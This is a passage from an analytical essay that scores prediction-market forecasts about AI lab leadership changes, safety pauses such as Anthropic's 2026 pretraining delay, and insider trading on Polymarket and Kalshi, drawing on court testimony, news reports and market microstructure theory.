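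Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors who fired Altman, had other reasons. In a deposition for the Musk case on October 1, 2025, he confirmed that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, undermining executives and setting them against one another. He also testified that he had at one point supported Toner's removal from the board, so the attempt to remove her is very unlikely to have been his main objection to Altman.

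Murati, who supplied many of the screenshots in the memo, made similar complaints. She testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Toner told the court that Murati's and Sutskever's concerns had materially advanced the board's own concerns. So traders had identified a real episode, but they probably gave it too much weight. Their favourite answer might have deserved only part of the payout under the rule that split it.

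Traders also considered a Reuters report that the firing resulted from a breakthrough in a model called Q*, which had learned to do mathematics. They thought Q* existed but was not a breakthrough and had played no part in the firing. A law firm's review later supported them on the last point. According to a published summary reported by Fortune (2024), the review found that the dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development.

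The firm's summary is limited evidence because it does not explain the loss of trust and because a committee of the new board had hired the firm. But Sutskever and Murati, who had both built the case against Altman, also described problems of honesty and management. Safety was indirectly involved, since Field lists OpenAI's safety processes among the subjects Altman had allegedly misled people about.

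Traders did worse on a rumour about what the board had tried after the firing. Astral Codex Ten does not say what the rumour was, but its description fits a merger with Anthropic, which traders doubted the board had attempted. Yet two weeks earlier, on November 20, CoinDesk had relayed a report in The Information that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had turned down a merger offer from OpenAI's board.

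Sutskever later confirmed in testimony that there had been a proposal to merge with Anthropic, which would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. He said the directors discussed it on a call with Anthropic's leaders that weekend. He opposed it and the other directors were more supportive, but practical obstacles soon ended the talks. He did not know which side had approached the other, so a market on whether OpenAI's board had proposed the merger might still be hard to settle. Even so, traders had been too sceptical of a published report that was largely right.

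### How long the plan existed

Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the trial in May 2026, he said he had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to 93.5 The Lloyd, a radio station's news site. He objected to the word "planning" because for most of that time he did not think Altman could be removed. He was waiting until most board members were not obviously friendly with Altman, which happened after several directors left in quick succession.

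Those departures were public, so an outsider could have worked out that six directors remained and that four votes would be enough to remove the chief executive. But outsiders couldn't see that the four directors other than Altman and his ally Greg Brockman were losing trust in Altman. By Toner's account, they were seriously discussing firing him around the time of the dispute over her October paper. They signed the termination document on November 16 and announced the firing the next day.

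One director had been considering firing Altman for at least a year, and the group had discussed it for perhaps a few weeks, but the signed decision was secret for only about a day. A trader with perfect information in September would have known that the chief scientist wanted Altman gone, which would have justified a higher probability of a firing than the market gave, though nowhere near certainty.

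Sutskever sent the memo only to the independent directors, using a form of disappearing email, because he was worried about leaks. He feared that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would find a way to make them disappear. Altman had access to almost everything at OpenAI as chief executive, but he knew no more about this decision than an outsider until he was told on a video call on the day of the announcement.

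### Later departures and the base rate

In December 2023, Manifold traders expected Sutskever to stay at OpenAI, but not as leader of its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. He was still at the company on January 1, the deadline for a Polymarket question about whether he would stay, but he resigned in May 2024. Whether the Manifold forecast was wrong therefore depends on the deadline used to judge it.

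Kalshi let traders bet on which directors would leave the board. On the morning after Altman's return, they put the chance of departure at up to 17% for Adam D'Angelo and about 80% for Sutskever. D'Angelo stayed and Sutskever left, so the squared errors were at most 0.03 and about 0.04, respectively. The forecasts required little foresight because OpenAI had announced the night before that its initial new board would include D'Angelo and two new members.

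Most later contracts have been about Altman. A contract on whether he would leave between December 29, 2024 and March 31, 2025 drew 1,288 traders and $84,000 in volume, according to Struct. He was still chief executive when it expired. In May 2026, traders gave him an 18% chance of leaving before 2027, according to Betapoly, a site where people practise trading on the same questions. They gave Andy Jassy of Amazon a 9% chance and Sundar Pichai of Google, which owns DeepMind, 4%.

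In June, Kalshi's price implied a 16% chance that OpenAI would have a new chief executive by the end of 2026, as listed on Solflare's *Sam Altman replaced as OpenAI CEO this year?*. That month Jordi Visser, an analyst at 22V Research, said he would be shocked if Altman was still running OpenAI in a year, according to Liverance (2026), in *I'd Be Shocked If Within a Year Sam Altman Is Still Running*. If "shocked" means that Visser gave Altman at most a 10% chance of staying, he gave a departure at least a 90% chance. Kalshi's price implies about a 28% chance over a full year if the rate stays the same. The two forecasts differ enough that a single outcome will strongly favour one of them.

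Such forecasts are usually compared with the rate at which companies change their leaders. Boards of large American public companies force out roughly 3% of chief executives in a typical year, and around 10% leave for any reason. Estimates vary because a board can describe a forced exit as a retirement. At 3% a year, the chance of a firing in the ten weeks before November 17, 2023 was about 0.6%. A forecast of 0.6% would have been sensible, even though its squared error would have been 0.99, close to the maximum of 1.

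Kalshi's 16% for roughly the second half of 2026 was about three times the public-company rate for departures of any kind. Traders had some reason for the higher figure. The board had fired Altman once before, and Musk was asking for his removal from leadership, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Public companies are also an imperfect comparison because the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI in 2023 did not answer to shareholders, who might have objected before it voted to fire Altman.

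Altman became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019 and was fired once in the seven years to mid-2026, a rate of about 14% a year. But people study OpenAI's leadership so closely partly because of that firing, so a rate based on the company's history is likely to be too high for other labs.

Resolved forecasts about the leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI appear scarce, so the record leaves out many uneventful years in which a low probability of a leadership change would have been right. We can't judge from a single firing whether traders were wrong to give it a low probability. If they gave each of 100 similar chief executives a 1% chance of being fired, they should expect one firing, and the news coverage would focus on it.

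### A second founder's return

Nvidia is not an AI lab, but it makes the chips that most labs use and provides a rare second case. Its founder, Jensen Huang, resigned as chief executive amid a scandal on November 12, 2026, and the board reinstated him 11 days later. Traders failed to predict either decision. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang is likely to keep his job for now* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that traders expected him to stay three days before he resigned.

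After Jensen Huang resigned, Polymarket's *Jensen Huang rejoins NVIDIA by...?* gave him a 5.8% chance of returning by the end of November, 10.8% by the end of December and 31% by the end of 2027. The squared error on the November contract was 0.89. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Betting markets see a longtime Nvidia insider as the favorite* that Ian Buck, a longtime Nvidia executive, was the favourite to succeed him on Kalshi, at 37%.

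By November 16, there were reports that Huang was discussing a comeback, and Pringle (2026), in *Nvidia stock teeters again*, put the odds of one by the next year at 40%. On the evening of November 22, however, Polymarket traders gave him only an 11% chance of being the next chief executive. President Trump publicly called for his reinstatement that night, but his odds had risen only to 19% by early Monday. They jumped to 97% when Nvidia confirmed his return, according to Grigera Naón (2026), in *Prediction markets put Jensen Huang's odds of returning at 11% on Sunday*.

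The 40% and the 11% may not conflict, since Huang could have returned after someone else had held the job. But a lack of money can't explain the low price on the eve of his return, because the market on Nvidia's next chief executive drew more than $11 million, about 30 times the volume of Polymarket's contract on Altman's return. Kalshi's traders had put the chance of Altman's return at 76% before it became official, after days of reports on the negotiations and a public revolt by most of the staff. Leaks from the negotiations may matter more to a market's accuracy than the amount of money in it.

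Despite the low odds on Huang, Edwin Dorsey bet on his return and won $927,000 on Kalshi, according to CBS News' *Kalshi trader won $927,000 predicting Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia* (2026). Dorsey may have judged the board better than other traders did, or he may have been lucky. He has since bet that Huang will keep the job.

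## Forecasts of safety pauses and withheld models

Until the autumn of 2026, forecasters thought it unlikely that a leading AI lab would announce a pause for safety reasons. In mid-2025, they gave a 2.5% chance that one of three labs would do so before 2026, and none did. In June 2026, the price of a broader prediction-market contract implied a 13% chance of a pause before 2027. On November 30, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model and stopped releasing new frontier models, its most capable ones, to the general public. Whether this counts as a pause depends on the forecasting question, because each question defined a pause differently.

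### The questions and their prices

Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing all* (2024) had the strictest requirements. At least one of the three labs had to announce a pause in all training runs above a certain size and give safety as the reason. A pause of any length would have counted, even a single day. In mid-2025, the median forecast among 85 forecasters was 2.5%.

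By late 2025, the median had fallen to 0.1%, the site's minimum. Much of the fall came about because less time remained for a pause to happen. If a pause was equally likely in every week, a 2.5% chance over six months leaves about 0.1% for the last week. Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023) asked about a shared commitment to constrain AI capabilities, and its forecast also fell during 2025, from 10% to 0.5%.

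Manifold users traded a copy of the pause question, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*, and put the chance at 4% with roughly a year remaining. At about the same time, traders in another Manifold market gave a 16% chance that OpenAI would voluntarily pause its capabilities research (work to make models more powerful) before 2027. These prices are hard to reconcile, because a 4% yearly chance for any of the three labs comes to about 8% over two years, and the chance for OpenAI alone should be lower. The looser wording of the OpenAI question may explain part of the gap. Play-money traders also have little reason to correct a price when the bet won't pay out for two years.

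A broader market, Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, stood at 25%, but only three people had traded it. To count, a company had to be worth more than $100 billion or have revenue above $50 billion, and give safety as its main reason. Halting the training of specific models or delaying a product would be enough.

The 13% price comes from a Kalshi contract that pays if xAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or OpenAI pauses "any AI research training or development" for safety reasons before 2027. Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* reproduces the contract. Kalshi uses The New York Times to verify the outcome.

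By October, traders had become much more willing to bet on a pause. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) reported that price on October 10. A 40% chance over three weeks implies about 2.4% a day for Anthropic alone, more than 30 times the rate of about 0.07% a day that Kalshi's June price implied for four labs together.

Some of that increase was reasonable, because in September Anthropic's chief executive had called on his own company and its rivals to improve AI capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). But a jump of that size may also reflect thin trading or a looser definition of a pause.

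Anthropic made its announcement a month after the October deadline. Unless something else qualified earlier, the contract resolved No, and the 40% price had a squared error of 0.16. Anthropic had planned to begin training the model in November, so its managers could well have been discussing a delay in October. If they had already decided on one, the traders who bet on Yes predicted the decision correctly but lost money because Anthropic had not yet announced it.

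### What Anthropic announced

The delay applies to pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large amount of text. Amodei (2026) said in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had moved the start from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended). According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, no safety or security incident prompted the decision.

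Anthropic halted general releases of new advanced models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company kept its existing models on sale and moved more than 100 technical employees off the teams that advance its models' capabilities. Anthropic wanted its safety and security measures to keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

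The third measure is a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment, which Anthropic describes as an experiment.

Amodei did not describe the training delay as a pause. In the same essay, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. ABC News' headline, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), also does not use the word "pause", though StanislavKrym's title does. Whether reporters call the delay a pause could affect the outcome of a contract that depends on news coverage.

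### Which questions the announcement would settle

| Question | Chance given | Does the announcement fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: a lab pauses all large training runs before 2026 | 2.5% in mid-2025, 0.1% in late 2025 | Probably not, and it came 11 months too late |
| Manifold: OpenAI pauses capabilities research before 2027 | 16% around the start of 2025 | No, it concerns a different lab |
| Manifold: a large technology company limits AI development before 2027 | 25% in 2026 | Almost certainly |
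| Kalshi: one of four labs pauses any training or development before 2027 | 13% in June 2026 | Probably |
| Polymarket: Anthropic pauses training by October 31, 2026 | 40% on October 10, 2026 | No, it came a month too late |

The broad Manifold market is the easiest to judge. Anthropic delayed training a specific model and held back releases, citing safety. It has also been worth far more than $100 billion since its shares began trading in November.

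Kalshi's contract is less clear. One could argue for Yes from the word "any" and because training would have been under way in December if Anthropic had not been worried about safety. The case for No is that a company can only pause something it has started, and that Amodei explicitly rejected a pause in AI development. Yes seems the more natural reading, because the contract covers any training rather than AI development as a whole.

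It was unclear in early December whether Kalshi had settled the contract or anyone had disputed it. The 13% price dates from more than five months before the announcement, so it doesn't show whether traders anticipated the decision.

Kalshi may have been able to settle the contract as Yes without Anthropic's announcement. The two-week halt to some of Astra's training, disclosed by OpenAI in August, was a pause in the ordinary sense, and the main doubt is whether the security incident behind it counts as a safety reason. In October, OpenAI also stopped training its frontier models on the live internet because of "significant risks", according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026). This is weaker grounds for a Yes, because OpenAI changed how it trains its models but kept training them.

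On a literal reading, 13% was far too low, because labs employ thousands of people and some team is likely to interrupt an experiment for safety reasons in any six-month period, usually without telling the public. Traders in June were probably thinking of something more dramatic, such as a lab halting all its large training runs, and 13% may have been quite high for that.

The announcement would have been hard for Metaculus to judge even if the question had still been open. If the delayed model was to be Anthropic's largest, the company had in effect paused all training above some size, but Amodei mentioned only one model and gave no threshold. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the six weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, somebody inside would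 probably expose it. Outsiders can't easily settle this, because only Anthropic knows its original schedule.

### How much the delay changes

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used its own model to estimate how long Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The postponement is much shorter than the delay because Anthropic has not stopped the research that makes its models better.

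The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic keeps to it for as long as AI systems are speeding up AI research. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that during each wait, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two sets of estimates look consistent, since the delay grows with more distant milestones, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so any mistake in it would affect both.

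When Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", he is comparing it with the gaps between labs. American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lab that waits six weeks could lose much of its lead. Such a delay can set one company back and still have little effect on when the first dangerous system appears.

Investors did not seem to expect a large cost. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The shares had been volatile since their debut, so the rise is weak evidence. Still, 24/7 Wall St. had warned in October that a pause of any length would hurt suppliers of chips and power, and traders in a pause contract may have imagined something on that scale.

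Häggström considers the 14-day waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He had earlier compared Amodei's approach to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour. After reading about the waiting period, he changed the 50 to 85. A contract on whether a lab pauses pays the same for a six-week delay as for a permanent stop, so someone could forecast the announcement perfectly and still consider the pause inadequate.

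### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. The organisations were to use it to secure their own software. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei later said that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety reasons.

There seem to be no public forecasts of that decision from before Anthropic announced it. To make one, an outsider would have had to know that the model existed and suspect what it could do. General questions about pauses would not have helped much, since most were about training. Only the broad Manifold wording, which includes delayed products, comes close to covering the decision. Anthropic's shares were also not yet publicly traded, so there was no public share price that might have reflected expectations.

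Later markets covered who would get the model. One Polymarket contract, on whether Anthropic would provide Mythos to the US government by April 30, rose from 3 cents to 100 cents in a day. Orrery's *The market moved* recorded no trading volume for it, so the 3-cent price was probably not anyone's considered forecast. In July, Orrery listed a 31-cent price on the US government removing public access to "another" Anthropic model in 2026, with $10,400 in volume. That contract concerns a decision by the government, which may withdraw a model the lab wants to keep selling.

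Kalshi's September price of 13% to 14% for a public release of Mythos before 2027 looks right so far, since Anthropic's halt to general releases made a release less likely. Traders could have arrived at that price without predicting the halt, by assuming that Anthropic would keep treating Mythos as it had since April.

### Written policy and past conduct

A forecaster could instead start from a lab's written promises. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of that promise in February 2026.

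Forecasts of such changes are scarce. The closest examples, such as the Metaculus question on a joint statement, concern new promises. Manifold users also gave a 13% chance that OpenAI would commit to delaying a release if the testing group ARC Evals (now METR) thought the model dangerous. Neither question covered whether a lab might withdraw a promise it had already made.

To turn a written policy into a probability, a forecaster has to estimate how likely the lab is to reach the threshold for a pause, to follow its own rule and to tell the public. Hypothetical chances of 30%, 60% and 70% multiply to 13%, the same as Kalshi's June price. Chances of 50%, 80% and 90% multiply to 36%. An outsider would struggle to tell which set is more accurate, because the chance of reaching the threshold depends on the lab's internal tests and the chance of following the rule depends on how its managers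 behave under commercial pressure.

A forecaster can make a simpler estimate from the labs' past conduct. Suppose the forecaster knows of no announced pause in training at the four labs in the seven half-years from the start of 2023 to the middle of 2026. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule for rare events, adds one to the number of events, adds two to the number of periods, and divides the first by the second. The estimated chance of an announced pause in the next half-year is then one in nine, or 11%.

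The estimate rises if delayed and restricted releases also count. OpenAI postponed an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run, for further safety tests in July 2025, and Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026. At least two of the seven half-years then contain such an event, so the same rule gives at least three in nine, or 33%. Including these events triples the forecast. Question wording made a similar difference between Manifold's 25% and Metaculus' 2.5%.

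Forecasters relying on Anthropic's policy and those relying on its past conduct can both put the chance of a pause in training at a little over 10%. They differ more on what form a pause would take. Someone relying on the policy would have watched for an incident or a model that crossed a danger threshold. But Amodei said that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, and the company delayed the model to meet it. A reader of the old requirements could not have worked this out. Someone relying on past conduct would have expected what Anthropic announced, a limited, temporary measure that left existing products on sale.

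Conduct was the better guide here, but a forecaster also has to count the times a lab did not hold back. Constantin's account of Mythos comes from Amodei's defence of the company, where he had reason to choose favourable examples. Mowshowitz (2026) gives a more mixed account in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writing that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways that are not obvious.

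Amodei's September essay was probably more useful than either the policy or the older record. In it, he committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outside experts with roughly an employee's access, and the company had begun working with them by late November. He also called for slower progress, and Anthropic announced its delay 11 weeks later. Someone who believed the essay in October would have expected Anthropic to slow down without stopping. To price Polymarket's contract, they would also have had to guess whether a slowdown would come within three weeks and whether it would count as a pause.

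### How little one outcome can prove

If Kalshi's contract resolves Yes, the 13% price will have a squared error of 0.76 and a log score of −2.04. Both scores are poor, but about one in eight events given a 13% chance should happen, so a single Yes would not show whether 13% was a good forecast.

The outcome would still be some evidence about which forecaster is more reliable. Suppose a second forecaster had given the same contract a 40% chance of resolving Yes. A Yes is about three times as likely if she is right as if the 13% forecaster is right, so someone who had trusted them equally beforehand should then put about 75% on her being the one who is right. But that evidence would depend on a single ruling about whether a delay is a pause, and the opposite ruling would favour the 13% forecaster by roughly 1.5 to 1.

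A No is little help in judging which of two very low forecasts was better. When the Metaculus deadline passed without a pause, a forecast of 2.5% had a squared error of 0.0006 and a forecast of 0.1% had a squared error of 0.000001. Both scores are excellent and the difference between them is negligible, although the first forecast was 25 times as high as the second. Someone who forecasts 2.5% on every question should expect only one Yes in 40 questions.

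Testing 13% forecasts properly would take far more questions than the labs provide. With 100 independent questions, a calibrated forecaster would expect 13 to resolve Yes, but anything from 7 to 19 would be unremarkable. At five such questions a year, collecting 100 would take 20 years.

Anthropic's new commitments allow more specific questions, such as whether pretraining begins in January and whether the company observes the 14-day wait after each new model. Forecasts on these questions could be scored within months, but only Anthropic's own staff and perhaps the evaluators it has let in would know the answers.

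## Trading by insiders and what it reveals in prices

An employee who knows a lab's launch date can make money by betting on it, and the bet moves the price towards the truth. Anyone watching the price may then learn something the lab has not announced. Trading on knowledge that the rest of the market lacks is called informed trading, whether or not it is lawful. Analysts have found suspicious bets on several OpenAI decisions, but they can rarely tell whether an insider placed them. Economic theory suggests that a careful insider reveals only part of what they know through their trades.

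### How much an insider gives away

The standard theory comes from the economist Albert Kyle's 1985 paper *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. Its simplest version has a single round of trading. One insider knows what an asset is worth, v. Other people, called noise traders, buy and sell for unrelated reasons. A market maker takes the other side of every order but sees only the total, and sets a price that breaks even on average:

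p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

Here p₀ is the price before trading, x is the insider's order, u is the noise traders' combined order, and λ (lambda) is how much the price rises for each extra contract people buy.

Noise orders average out to zero, so the insider expects a profit of x(v − p₀ − λx) from buying x contracts. Buying more contracts raises the price of each one. The expected profit is largest at x = (v − p₀)/(2λ), and an order of that size moves the price, on average, halfway from p₀ to the true value v.

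Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a launch happens costs 40 cents, and an employee knows the launch will happen. Every 1,000 contracts she buys raise the price by one cent, and she pays the final price for all of them. If she buys 30,000, the price rises to 70 cents and she makes 30 cents on each, or $9,000. If she buys 50,000, the price rises to 90 cents and she makes only $5,000. An outsider who sees a price of 70 cents might think the launch is still uncertain, although the employee knows it will happen.

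The noise traders' orders help conceal the insider's. Kyle assumes that v and u follow normal distributions with standard deviations σᵥ and σᵤ, so λ must equal σᵥ/(2σᵤ) for the market maker to break even. If σᵤ doubles, λ halves, and the insider trades twice as much and earns twice as much. The price becomes no more accurate, because her order and the noise grow in the same proportion. In each case, the market maker's uncertainty about v, measured as a variance, falls by exactly half.

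The halfway rule assumes a normal distribution, so it is only a rough guide to prediction markets, where contracts pay either nothing or a dollar. It also assumes one insider and one round of trading. In Kyle's version with many rounds, the insider spreads her orders out, and the price approaches the true value by the end. Several insiders with the same secret reveal it faster, since each wants to buy before the others do.

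On September 2, 2026, Kalshi's GPT-6 price jumped from 17 cents to about 84, four-fifths of the way to a dollar. If someone at OpenAI had leaked the name, a jump of that size would fit several informed buyers, or one whom other traders copied, better than a lone insider trading in a single round. It would also fit outsiders who changed their minds without inside information.

### Why other traders leave

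Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a more extreme result in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (1982). Suppose rational traders share the same initial beliefs and already hold positions that suit them when they receive private information. If they all know that everyone is willing to make a trade, know that the others know it, and so on, then none of them can expect to gain from it. For example, when an employee offers 40 cents for a launch contract, other traders can infer that it is probably worth more, so no sensible person sells to her.

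People trade on prediction markets because they enjoy gambling, want to offset a risk, or overestimate how well informed they are. An insider needs these traders because her profit comes from their losses.

In a model that Milgrom published with Lawrence Glosten in 1985, a market maker who fears insiders charges traders more than the fair price when selling and pays them less when buying. In the example below, the chance of a launch is 40%, insiders always bet correctly, and everyone else buys or sells at random.

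| Share of traders who are insiders | Cost of buying Yes | Received for selling Yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40¢ | 40¢ |
| 20% | 50¢ | 31¢ |
| 50% | 67¢ | 18¢ |

When half the traders are insiders, an ordinary trader pays 67 cents for a contract worth 40 cents on the public evidence. Many ordinary traders will stop trading, which raises the insiders' share and further widens the gap between buying and selling prices. In the worst case, trading stops and outsiders learn nothing new from the price. Even a gap just over 10 cents can make Polymarket's displayed percentage misleading, because the site then shows the price of the last trade, which may have happened before the insiders arrived.

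### Suspicious bets on OpenAI

At least one AI lab employee has traded on inside information. In early 2026, Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive, told staff that the company had dismissed an employee who used confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". A Wired report, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, describes this as the first confirmed dismissal of its kind at a large technology company. OpenAI did not name the employee or identify the trades, so outsiders cannot check whether the trades moved a price.

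The same report includes an analysis by Unusual Whales, a financial data firm. Polymarket's public blockchain records every trade under the address of a wallet, an account whose owner is usually anonymous. Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023. The positions included bets on the release dates of GPT-5, the video generator Sora and OpenAI's web browser, and on whether Sam Altman would keep his job.

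The clearest cluster of trades came before OpenAI launched its browser in October 2025. In the 40 hours before the launch, 13 new wallets staked a total of $309,486 on the right outcome, almost as much as the entire volume of Polymarket's contract on Altman's return in 2023. The buyers' profit depends on the price they paid. It would have been about $309,000 at 50 cents a contract and about $34,000 at 90 cents.

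Unusual Whales pointed to a new wallet that placed a large bet on Altman's return two days after his firing, made over $16,000 and never bet again. The wallet may belong to the trader CoinDesk described, whose $30,000 bet at an average of 65 cents would have earned about $16,200. If so, the trader bought when the price already implied that Altman was more likely than not to return. They may also have held the bet while the price fell to 10 cents that Sunday night, which would suggest either a high tolerance for risk or very good information.

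A smaller case followed in December 2025. The Information reported that a handful of accounts had bet during the preceding week that OpenAI would release a new language model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000. An outsider who had heard rumours of an imminent release could have placed the same bets, so the profits alone are weak evidence of insider trading.

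These sums are small compared with the pay of many AI researchers. Kyle's model predicts this for thin markets, where even a modest order moves the price and reduces the insider's profit.

### How flags can be wrong

Unusual Whales looked at the age of each account, its trading history and the size of its bet, among other factors. A new account that makes one large, successful bet and then stops trading will look suspicious by all of these measures. But a board crisis or a product launch also attracts people who have never used a prediction market, and some of them will bet heavily, win and then stop trading.

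Judging how suspicious the 13 browser wallets were requires knowing how many new wallets bet on the wrong outcome in those 40 hours. If 13 did, publicity alone might explain the cluster. One person can also open many wallets, so the 13 matching bets may come from one decision. That would make deliberate concealment more likely but weaken the evidence that a secret had spread widely.

A fairly good test for insider trading can still produce more false alarms than real cases. Suppose insiders hold 20 of 1,000 positions. A test that flags 70% of insider positions and 3% of the rest would flag 14 insider positions and about 29 others, so about two-thirds of its flags would be wrong. Nobody has published comparable error rates for the 77 OpenAI positions.

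Careful insiders can escape such tests. An insider who has used the same account for years, bets on many subjects and adds a small OpenAI position would look like any other hobbyist. The flags are best at finding people who hurried or did not expect anyone to look. Outsiders cannot run these tests on Kalshi, because the exchange does not publish its customers' trading histories.

### The Google case

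Prosecutors accuse Michele Spagnuolo, a software engineer who had worked at Google since 2014, of using confidential data to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket. The bets concerned Google's "Year in Search", its annual list of the people and subjects whose search popularity rose most. Axios' *Google engineer charged in $1.2M Polymarket case* reported that police arrested him in New York in May 2026 on charges of commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. A judge released him on a $2.25 million bond.

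According to *Prosecutors issue Google insider trading charges* (Grantham-Philips, 2026), the complaint alleges that Spagnuolo first bet that the rapper Kendrick Lamar would top the list, then placed new bets on the singer D4vd when Google's internal figures put D4vd ahead. Google published the results on December 4, 2025. An outsider who had copied the early trades would have lost money, even though the trader had access to Google's own figures. An employee who bets on a launch date can be just as wrong if managers later move the date.

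Google said that all employees could access the data through an internal tool. Someone is more likely to trade on a secret that thousands of people can look up than on one known only to a few directors, such as the plan to dismiss Altman.

On September 2, 2026, Spagnuolo asked the court to dismiss the charges, and it appears not to have ruled by early December. He has not denied using internal information, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026). His lawyers argue that the bets were ordinary gambling and not swaps, a type of financial contract that the Commodity Exchange Act covers. They also argue that American law did not apply to an Italian citizen living in Zurich and using a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google.

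Other cases support both sides of the first argument. Prosecutors have charged an American soldier, Gannon Van Dyke, with using classified information to bet on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. They argue that contracts on the capture "are inherently economic" and therefore count as swaps (Tupikova 2026, *DOJ Says the Green Beret's Maduro Contracts Are Swaps*). But in November a federal judge in Manhattan held that sports contracts from the company Novig are not swaps (Tupikova 2026, *Novig Contracts Are Not Swaps, New York Judge Rules*).

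The Novig ruling helps Spagnuolo, although it concerned a different company and New York's gambling laws. For AI labs, the important question is how a court would classify a bet on a product launch. Launches can move share prices and revenue, so prosecutors would probably find it easier to argue that a launch is economic than that a list of popular searches is.

### Searching the whole of Polymarket

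Gómez-Cram and co-authors looked for informed traders across all of Polymarket, using data on 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion in trading from 2023 to 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) explains their method. For each account that had traded on at least ten events, they kept the markets, prices, amounts and times of every trade, but randomly swapped buying and selling for each event. They did this 10,000 times and classed the account as skilled if its real profit ranked in the top 5% against the simulated profits.

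About 54,000 accounts, or 3.14% of the total, passed the test. Their trades predicted both the next price changes and the final outcomes, so much of the accuracy of prices seems to come from a small informed minority. Luck could explain some of these results, but when the researchers repeated the test on a separate set of events, 44% of the skilled accounts passed again, compared with about 5% expected from luck alone.

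Passing the test does not show that a trader had inside information. Someone who understands basketball well would pass, as would someone who repeatedly traded on military secrets. A lab employee who placed a single bet on a launch would not be tested at all. Profit is an even poorer sign of inside information, since the lucky winners, who made money but did not pass the test, took about 69% of the platform's gains.

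Gómez-Cram and co-authors used a second method to look for people who trade on a single secret. They flagged 1,950 accounts that were new, concentrated on one event, made large and profitable bets, and then became inactive. Three of these had bet on the Venezuelan operation, and the profit of the most important one matched the sum in Van Dyke's indictment to the dollar. The method can therefore find an account that prosecutors also consider suspicious, but we can't infer from this match how many of the other 1,947 accounts belonged to insiders.

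Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir searched much more broadly. They scored trades by profit, timing, how consistently the trader backed one side, and the size of the bet relative to other people's bets and to the trader's other bets. They flagged 210,718 wallet-market pairs with total profits of about $143 million. The average profit was roughly $680, so most of these positions earned far less than the ones that make headlines.

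Nechepurenko (2026) reports in *ForesightFlow* that the flagged trades won 69.9% of the time, far more often than chance would explain. But profit was one of the criteria for flagging a trade, so some of that success comes from the selection method. Even allowing for the different units, the gap between 1,950 accounts and more than 200,000 positions shows how much an estimate of insider trading depends on the definition.

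None of these studies shows that following suspicious accounts would help an outsider predict when something will happen. Fan and colleagues found no group of accounts whose trades improved forecasts of timing beyond what current prices already showed.

### Measuring a leak from the price

Nechepurenko took a different approach and measured how much of a secret had reached the price before the news became public. The Information Leakage Score is

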